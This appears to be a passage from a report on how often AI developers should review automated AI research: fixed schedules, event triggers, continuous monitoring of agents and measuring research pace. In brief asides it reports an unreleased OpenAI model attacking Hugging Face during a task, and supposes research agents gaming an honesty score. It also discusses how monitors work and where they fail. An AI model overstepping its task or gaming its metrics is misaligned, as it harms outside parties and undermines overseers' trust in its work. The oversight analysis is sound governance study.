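The reviews of the August report took about as long. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after 67 days, although they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its eleven-week investigation and published that review after 83 days. These figures count days from each report's publication,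 so they do not show how long the reviewers worked.

Such delays are an argument against very short intervals. If Anthropic had published its third report on 14 November, three months after the second, it would have had nine days to take account of METR's November review. An interval closer to six months gives outsiders time to comment and the company time to act on what they find.

The reports have also made public information that Anthropic might otherwise have kept private. thezvi was sceptical of them at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. One disclosure, according to The Next Web, was that filters that block help with biological weapons were not running on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

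The first Risk Report, which came out during that period, listed such filters among Anthropic's protections. A company can report only the problems it has found by the deadline. A fixed date ensures that it regularly reports what it knows, but someone still has to look for the problems it hasn't found. A direction review that relied on the agents' own summaries of their work would have the same limitation.

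### Monthly, quarterly and yearly duties

Other schedules run from a month to a year. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned monthly internal reports. Judging by Anthropic's experience, a month leaves little time for new testing, so a monthly report is better suited to collecting existing evidence and flagging what needs a closer look. Because the reports were internal, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to the schedule.

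California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, contains the legal duty most relevant to automated research. Large developers of frontier models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

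Internal use includes having models carry out AI research, so this duty covers systems the public never sees. However, the quarterly deadline applies to reporting and does not specify how thorough an assessment must be or require a new one each quarter. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they arrive on time. They also cannot infer Anthropic's schedule from its Risk Reports, because the company addresses the law's requirements in separate documents.

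The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Signatories also assess their whole framework at least once a year. A model that a company uses only for its own research is not on the market, so it would not need the six-month updates.

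| Recurring duty | Interval | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal reports (2023) | one month | people inside the company |
| Anthropic's updates on reported breaches of its policy | three months | its board |
| Summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53 | three months, or another schedule the developer sets | a California state office |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | three to six months | the public, with redactions |
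| Updated model reports under the EU code | six months | the EU's AI Office |
| Outside check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | about a year | not specified |

The shorter intervals, a month or a quarter, are mostly for summaries and internal updates, while more thorough assessments have up to six months or a year. Regulators and companies seem to agree roughly on how much work fits into a given period, but none has shown that its interval is the right one.

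### When research speeds up

Fixed review intervals cover more and more progress as research accelerates, which is the obvious objection to them. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At that rate, the 171 days between the two Risk Reports saw about as much progress as 325 days at the old pace.

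Over the same months, Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Reviews would now have to happen about every 3.2 months (2.1 to 4 months across METR's range) to cover as much progress as six months did in 2024. That is close to the three-month interval that Anthropic gave up because it led to rushed testing. Faster research calls for more frequent reviews, which leave less time for each one.

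Evaluators may also be getting faster. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, especially because the pace of progress only about doubled. But even if evaluators only doubled their speed, they could do in three months what took them six in 2024.

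Anthropic already uses its models to help check its assessments. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment analysis. Relying more on such help would save time, but reviewers would then depend on the same kind of system they are supposed to examine. Some work, such as interviewing staff or deciding whether a line of research matters, would still move at human speed.

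A scheduled report's conclusions can become outdated before the next report is due. In its August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models were speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). METR then found that, as of October, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's next scheduled report may not appear until February.

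A shorter interval would bring Anthropic's answer sooner, but it would not have prevented the disagreement. METR had doubts about the models of 15 July, so the two organisations disagreed even about the period the August report covered.

The objection is therefore strongest against using dates alone. A date can still set the longest permitted gap between reviews while another rule triggers earlier ones. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, for instance, faster growth would have made the 4x trigger come first, and the six-month limit would still have covered improvements that did not set off that trigger.

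An organisation can also schedule shorter reviews between its full ones. Bengio and colleagues did this with the International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment backed by 30 countries. Nine months after the first edition, they judged that one report a year was too slow and published a shorter update while they continued to work on the next full edition.

A research organisation could likewise combine a brief monthly check with a thorough review twice a year. For the agents working on honesty, reviewers might spend an afternoon each month reading a sample of the model's answers to see whether higher scores still go with more honest behaviour. For the half-yearly review, they could spend several weeks gathering evidence that the agents had not selected and considering whether the programme should be using that honesty test at all.

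## Reviewing when something changes

An organisation can also hold a review whenever something notable happens, such as a surprising result or the release of a much stronger model, instead of using multiples or dates. Developers have moved towards this approach since 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped multiples of effective compute from their frameworks and now time their tests mainly by releases and changes in capability.

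The main attraction of reviewing when something changes is that scarce experts can spend their time on a model that has just learned to do something new rather than one that has barely changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a practical reason to economise, because the company was releasing better models more often than before and needed tests that could keep up. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy felt that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

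An event rule also covers changes that have little to do with progress. If a company starts letting customers fine-tune a model it released a year ago, people can do more with that model. A rule based on a compute multiple would not trigger a review, and the next scheduled review might be months away. With an event rule, nobody has to justify a figure such as 4x or six months.

### How Google DeepMind's numbers disappeared

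By 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind had removed the 6x and three-month figures that appeared in its May 2024 framework. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The version history in the current framework gives a date for version 2.0 but no reason for the change.

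"Regularly" implies a schedule but sets no interval, and Google DeepMind replaced this rule too. In version 3.0, published that September, it tied its assessments to events. It would assess each new frontier model for its first release outside the company, then reassess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, until it retired the model or released a more capable one. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this structure but adds a second condition for reassessment.

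### From a new model to a full assessment

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. Evaluators run tests aimed at specific threats, such as help with a biological weapon, and try to equip the model with the agent software and extra computing power that people are likely to give it. The company can skip the assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a critical level.

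Staff typically run a lighter check after each new round of post-training. They consider where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They compare it with the last version that had a full assessment, which lets small gains add up. Suppose staff treat a ten-point gain on a benchmark as material and each update adds four points. The third update would qualify, because it would score twelve points above the last fully assessed version. If staff compared each update only with the one before it, none would qualify.

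If a version has improved materially, staff ask whether the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. They may run shortened versions of the threat tests to find out. The company does a new full assessment only if the answer is yes. Version 3.1 added this condition, which spares evaluators from re-examining a model that has only become much better at something like translation. But it also allows a model to improve materially without a full assessment, as long as the company believes its earlier reasoning still holds.

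Between full assessments, the company relies on alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below the critical levels. A model that crosses one might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

To set an alert threshold, Google DeepMind has to estimate how far a model could advance before its next full assessment. Under the 2024 rule, that advance was 6x plus any growth during the test. Under the 2026 rule, it is the largest improvement that staff would consider immaterial. This replaces k in the earlier inequality, k × g^t ≤ b. An event rule therefore still has an interval, but Google DeepMind does not say how large a gain counts as material, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is wide enough.

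Since version 2.0, the framework has allowed the company to test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. Either could work, since more frequent tests reduce k and earlier alerts increase b. But the framework doesn't require either step, and someone first has to notice that progress has sped up.

Another clause could have the opposite effect. It allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. The two 2025 versions instead suggested adding further assessments when a model was still far from that level. There are good reasons to recalibrate a threshold that is triggered too early, and Anthropic's first policy also called for replacing tests that were too cautious. But a company that raised the threshold every time a model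 crossed it would gradually use up its buffer, even if each change looked reasonable at the time.

### What triggers a test at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
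- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, that makes the existing reports no longer applicable
- minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly large gains in capability

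OpenAI also tests a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. The framework no longer includes the 2x rule from 2023 or any other multiple of effective compute, and the removal is not among the twelve items in its change log.

The trigger for agentic systems is the most relevant to automated research because it covers agents that the public never sees. The trigger for minor updates is harder to apply because OpenAI has to do some testing to find out whether an update produced an unexpectedly large gain and therefore requires a test.

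Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. The tests that take little effort therefore run often, and the more demanding work happens only when the group sees a need for it.

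In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It is a companion to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said remained the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed.

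The companion also reintroduces a fixed schedule, under which OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It need not update them if the models' capabilities have not materially changed. Someone therefore has to consider regularly whether anything has changed, and the answer determines how much work follows. Research organisations could copy this arrangement with little effort, but it works only if the person deciding has checked properly for changes.

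### A finding within days

An event rule can work very quickly. In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes test results from the previous few days. On the night of 6 August, those results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its most severe level, for cyberattacks.

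Before it was certain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had put the model at the Critical level. Under a six-monthly schedule, the company might not have looked closely at Astra for months.

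In a less reassuring case that summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced work and introduced stricter controls. Here the harm itself prompted action, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's position that the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach.

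OpenAI was also late in revising its own rules. In April 2025, it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, a plan that depended on anticipating when one would. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and its September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 update.

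### Anthropic's off-cycle updates

Anthropic kept its scheduled reviews and added reviews triggered by specific events. Between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. This second rule covers risks from automated research and from misalignment in high-stakes settings.

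The 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when its staff start using the model. If Anthropic took two months to conclude that a model was significantly riskier, the public could learn of it three months after staff started using it without the company breaking its policy. That is still much sooner than the regular reports might reveal it, since they can leave a change undisclosed for up to seven months.

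Anthropic left itself less discretion with its rule that Risk Reports must cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such a model counts as posing significantly greater risks, whatever the tests show. The rule depends on how the company uses the model, which is easier to observe than how dangerous the model is.

The rule is still open to interpretation because the policy does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". A company could say that its research is not fully autonomous because someone briefly looks at the agents' results every Friday, even if this never changes anything. The rule also appears among those for regular reports, so it is unclear whether starting such research would trigger the 30-day period.

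Anthropic does report on unreleased models. Its August Risk Report revealed one more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The rules may not have required this disclosure, since Anthropic can also include models voluntarily.

Review can also happen earlier, before a model starts work inside the company. At Anthropic, the official responsible for the policy approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments. Google DeepMind lists automating machine-learning research as an example of a high-risk internal use. Once a model reaches a relevant capability level, an internal body must accept the remaining risk before any such use begins.

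It is easier to say no at this point, because nobody has invested months in the work. But approval happens once, and a programme can go wrong later. In the example of the agents working on honesty, reviewers on the first day could not have known that the score would lose its meaning partway through the month. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by promising periodic risk assessments of models that might be able to evade basic oversight, although it does not say how often.

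### Monitoring all the time

If any action by an agent could be the event that calls for a review, checks have to be almost continuous. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to analyse them, which it calls having "eyes on everything". By February 2026, it already had several kinds of internal monitoring, including automated checks on how staff used its coding agent.

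OpenAI has a similar system. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the company reviews coding agents' sessions after they end, including the models' reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. For a newer system, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This speed requires more computing, and Constantin puts the new monitoring's overhead at about 20%.

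These systems check for conduct that someone can describe in advance, so they can compare what happened with a rule or an instruction. OpenAI's monitor checks for agents that depart from what the user wanted or break security rules. Anthropic wants its monitor to catch security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude.

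People still have to decide what to do after an alert. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi discusses a case in which OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing after observing problems with it. The model was popular with staff, and withdrawing it slowed the company's work. An automated alert could have reported the problems, but a person would still have had to judge whether they justified the slowdown.

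Research can go in a bad direction without breaking any rule. The agents working on honesty were told to raise a score, and they did. Their organisation could monitor for this problem by keeping a second honesty test that the agents never see and setting an alarm for when the two scores diverge by more than a set amount. This would be the closest research equivalent of an alert threshold, and it might catch the problem weeks before a scheduled review.

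However, someone would have to think of the problem before setting an alarm for it, and the organisation would still have to decide whether to repair the test, try another method or stop the programme. To choose well, people would have to compare the programme with other work the agents could be doing. The logs would not be enough for this comparison because they contain only what the agents did.

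Monitoring does not always save experts' time, either. Suppose that agents complete 1,000 experiments a week and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, which makes ten false alarms a week, or 130 a quarter. If the programme goes seriously wrong once in that quarter and the monitor catches it, one alarm in 131 is real. At two hours per alarm, the false ones would take 20 hours a week, or half of one reviewer's time. Reviewers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then be more likely to miss the real problem.

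A monitor that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic used to check a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its principles for Claude. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run also found nothing. Stopping was a reasonable way to save resources if the existing reviews were good, but both checks could have missed the same problems.

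In its 2025 framework, OpenAI suggests testing monitors by having testers pose as a misbehaving agent to see whether the monitors detect it. A research organisation could similarly test whether its monitor catches poor research by planting a flawed result among the agents' findings.

Capability tests can also fail to detect changes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A model that is much better at research could then get the same score as its predecessor, and a check that relied on those tests would show no change.

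### Who decides that nothing has changed

The weakness of event-based rules is that whoever judges whether anything notable has changed also decides whether a review is due. If a company wrongly dismisses an improvement as immaterial, there may be no sign that it skipped a review, whereas a missed deadline is visible. Some triggers are much more prone to this problem than others.

| Company | Trigger | What follows | How much judgement the trigger needs |
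|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | First external release of a new frontier model | Full assessment | Little |
| Google DeepMind | A later version has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable | New full assessment | A lot |
| OpenAI | A deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Automated tests and a report | Little for new frontier models, more for updates |
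| Anthropic | An internal model could pose significantly greater risks | Public analysis within 30 days | A lot |
| Anthropic | The company uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Coverage in a Risk Report | Some |

Critics see these policies as promises that the companies can interpret for themselves. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the policy depends on trust, because it is flexible by design and the company can change it at any time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, since it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

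The companies do not let the evaluators decide alone. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. Google DeepMind reviews its framework, and whether it has followed it, at least once a year. Some of the companies' arrangements also involve outsiders.

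These measures help when someone inside the company notices a change and disagrees with how colleagues have classified it. They are weaker against pressure from leadership, at least at OpenAI, where leadership appoints the advisory group's members and can make decisions without the group. They also do little about changes that nobody notices.

Some faults involve no change. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's contractor chats had lacked filters against biological weapons since the company first deployed models with those safeguards, so there was no change to trigger a review. Anthropic's scheduled report in February also missed the gap, but a scheduled review at least gives people an occasion to check things that have stayed the same.

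A research organisation could make these judgements easier to check by recording each decision not to hold a review, along with the evidence for it. For the agents working on honesty, one entry might note that since the last full review the main score had risen six points and the hidden test score five, so the work could continue. If the next entry showed the main score up twelve points since that review but the hidden test score still up only five, a reader comparing the two entries could see that the decision to continue needed a better explanation.

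## Can the pace of automated research be measured?

People still have to decide how long research may run before the next review, whether they define the interval by multiples of effective compute, fixed dates or notable events. If the pace of automated research could be measured, an organisation could set the interval once, in units of progress, and reviews would come sooner whenever the work sped up. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tried to measure whether AI is speeding up their own research, and timing direction reviews by pace would require a similar measurement.

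### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its policy in October 2024 and has rewritten it several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), adopted in April, sets three conditions for the part of the threshold about speed, which the company calls "dramatic acceleration". The company must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve, compared with the rate without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than causes such as more staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also be possible that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

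Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications. In July it revised the definition again, and this time both changes made the threshold harder to meet.

| Condition | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as | the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | that rate, and also the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models |
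| Cause | automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | the same |
| Further acceleration | could follow if the trend continues | seems likely to follow if the trend continues |

A difficult case had come up in discussions of the April wording. Suppose research used to produce one unit of progress a year. Other factors, such as slower growth in computing, would now cut this to half a unit, but help from AI brings it back to one. Progress is twice what it would be without AI, so the company could meet the April threshold. But progress is no faster than before, so someone watching the models improve would notice nothing unusual.

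Anthropic decided that this case should not count. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If other factors keep offsetting the gains from AI, there is a good argument that the trend will continue. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That would be a poor way to time direction reviews, though it is a reasonable way to define runaway progress. In the example, half of the year's progress now depends on AI. An organisation that scheduled reviews by total progress would keep its old timetable while people did less and less of the work.

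Anthropic may be deliberately creating a milder version of this case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI's help to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said the company might drive at 90 and use the surplus to build the model in the right way. Taken literally, his numbers mean that capabilities would improve 1.5 times as fast as before while the company's research capacity more than tripled. A measure of capabilities progress would miss most of that extra work, including any safety research that had gone wrong.

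The July revision took effect a week before the date that Anthropic's August Risk Report describes, which invites suspicion. thezvi expects AI companies to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a threshold as crossed if a model is obviously risky but has not technically crossed it. Four months after the revision, Anthropic declared the stricter threshold met, so the new wording did not delay that finding for long.

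### A factor of 1.97

In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the unredacted report, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

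Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that even with access to the private figures, the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic mostly leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR still considered it plausible that Anthropic had.

METR based its later estimate of 1.9 on an index that Anthropic uses to summarise its models' benchmark scores. thezvi notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7. Unreleased models affected the result, and thezvi adds that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Outsiders therefore lack some of the data needed to check whether a company's research has sped up.

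The investigators gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 but said they would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the estimate also applies only to "well specified tasks". Benchmarks need tasks with clear answers, but a direction review deals with questions that lack them, such as whether an honesty test still measures honesty. Models could improve quickly on the benchmarks and slowly at choosing what to study, or the other way round.

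Working out how much of the acceleration AI caused is even harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives an estimate that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings an extra 0.9 years of progress. If AI supplied 80% of that extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times the old pace without it, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. On these figures, the company had not quite doubled its pace by either of the July comparisons, although a doubling is well within the uncertainty.

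### What Anthropic declared in November

On the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic had already made the underlying statement in an amended share prospectus on 10 November. It said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

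Only the part of the threshold about speed was involved. The other part applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and it was not yet close to being met. The day before the filing, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model. Zinner reports that the company did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Three weeks later, Amodei said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

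Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus and found that Anthropic's account changed within about two weeks:

- On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
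- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, and removed the sentence about current models.

The admission that Anthropic had missed an acceleration before matters to anyone who wants to time reviews by the pace of research. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they reflect research done months earlier. Suppose research doubles its pace in January and analysts confirm this in October. By then, the company has made as much progress in nine months as it would have made in eighteen at the old rate. If reviews become more frequent only after confirmation, they would have stayed at the old frequency for all nine months.

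Anthropic's policy avoids this delay by letting the company act on its forecasts. That is sensible for an alarm, because a mistaken forecast leads to some unnecessary precautions, while a late measurement could mean that precautions come after the danger. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, and the prospectus does not specify which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

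On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would report within weeks on the speed of its AI progress and where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. If he is right, companies have the most reason to keep secret the most informative measurements of pace.

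If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and strengthen internal testing of its safeguards. It will report on all of this in its Risk Reports. The policy does not require a pause or an earlier date for the next report.

Anthropic must also arrange a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. This duty may not apply yet, because the November determination was about the company's progress as a whole and Anthropic did not name a model that had crossed. To avoid this gap, an organisation that used pace to trigger direction reviews would need to state which programmes come up for review when the overall pace changes.

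### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

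On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, appeared to contradict this. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. The October finding is about how fast capabilities were rising, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about the cause. AI could contribute a great deal without changing the overall pace if other sources of progress were slowing, which is the case that led Anthropic to rewrite its threshold. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster. Four releases a year that each add three points to an index produce the same trend as two that each add six. Kavukcuoglu's remark may also refer partly to work finished after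 the October report.

The two statements are harder to reconcile if he was including Argon among the recent gains, because the company had credited that model's score to other causes. The October finding is stronger evidence about pace than an executive's remark in an interview, because it rests on a measurement. But "no significant speed-up" does not rule out a small one. METR had far more than benchmark scores to work with at Anthropic, and still could not rule out any pace between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. An increase of 20% or 30% could go unnoticed in an index for a long time.

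The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not conflict either, because they describe different companies. But each company uses its own index, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the research and how much from the way it is measured.

### More code, few more releases

Counting the work itself would avoid much of the delay in benchmark scores. Code is the obvious choice, since AI agents write a lot of it and computers record every change. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that shows how misleading such a count can be. AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

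At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding but produced 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding. The same change in how people worked would require an organisation to review 2.8 times as often if it held reviews after a fixed amount of coding, but 1.3 times as often if it held them after a fixed number of releases.

Bottlenecks are one likely explanation. Thomas Kwa of METR has used Anthropic's figures on code output to model how much faster its researchers work, and readers of his post discussed what happens when code is only part of a job. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and each project still needs the same mix of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects. If the other work took three quarters of the time, the researcher could finish at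 most a third more.

If s is the share of time that goes to work AI does not speed up, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/s. Code output that grows by more than this suggests that people are writing more code for each project, or that some of the code is wasted. The extra code may still be useful, for instance by letting a team test more ideas, but the team may not find good ideas any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

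The study has limits as evidence about automated research. The 180% is the largest effect in the study, so the gap between activity and releases would often be smaller. Releases vary in size, and a team might use the extra coding to improve each one instead of producing more. Downloads also depend on demand, which AI does not necessarily increase. Most importantly, the study concerns software, and research produces findings rather than releases. But research has at least as many steps between activity and a useful result, so a count of activity is unlikely to be a better measure there.

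### Four possible clocks

An organisation could still schedule direction reviews by a running count of the research, if it chose the right thing to count. The table compares four candidates. Lag is the delay between doing the work and counting it, and gaming means changing the count without changing the research.

| What to count | Lag | Ease of gaming | Connection to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent | Almost none | Hard to hide, but managers can charge it to another project | Weak, because cheap work can matter a great deal |
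| Experiments finished | Short | Very easy, by splitting or merging experiments | Weak, because most experiments change little |
| Findings that survive checking | Long, because checking takes time | Harder if the checkers are independent | Fairly strong for progress, but blind to failure |
| Equivalent months of human work | Short, once someone has estimated the size of the tasks | Moderate, because it depends on estimates | Fairly strong, because it tracks how much has happened without people |

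Compute is the easiest to count, since the organisation already pays for it. But according to METR's investigation, Anthropic's progress nearly doubled although growth in training compute did not accelerate, so a schedule tied to training compute would not have responded. Better algorithms also let researchers do more with the same compute, so each interval would gradually cover more research. Compute works best as a safeguard against a programme growing much larger than planned.

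Counting experiments has the same problem as counting lines of code, and agents can manipulate the count more easily. If a review is due after every 1,000 experiments, a team that wants fewer reviews can combine ten small experiments into one large one. An agent might also merge experiments to work more efficiently and postpone the review by accident.

Findings that survive checking are much closer to what the organisation wants from its research. Checking means that someone independent repeats the experiment or tests the result on new data. But a failing programme produces few such findings. Once the agents in the honesty example began to exploit the quirks of their test, none of their gains would survive a check against fresh questions. The count of surviving findings would stop rising, so the next review might never come due, even though the programme would need it most then.

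The organisation could fix this by treating a shortage of findings as a reason for review. It could also track the proportion of experiments that lead to a confirmed finding. Suppose a team used to run 100 experiments a month and confirm 10 findings. With better agents, it runs 280 and confirms 13. Its output has grown, but the proportion has fallen from 10% to less than 5%. The agents may be trying riskier ideas or running experiments with little purpose. A person would have to look at the work to tell which.

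The most natural way to schedule direction reviews may be by how many months the agents' work would have taken people. If people used to meet to discuss a project after three months of work, an organisation might want them to meet after agents have done the same amount. OpenAI already sorts research tasks by how long they would take a person, so developers have a starting point for estimating this.

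But the estimates can differ widely. Suppose a review is due after six months' worth of work at the old pace. It would come every fifteen days if Anthropic's employees are right that they are twelve times as productive, but only about every three months if the benchmarks are the better guide. METR had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

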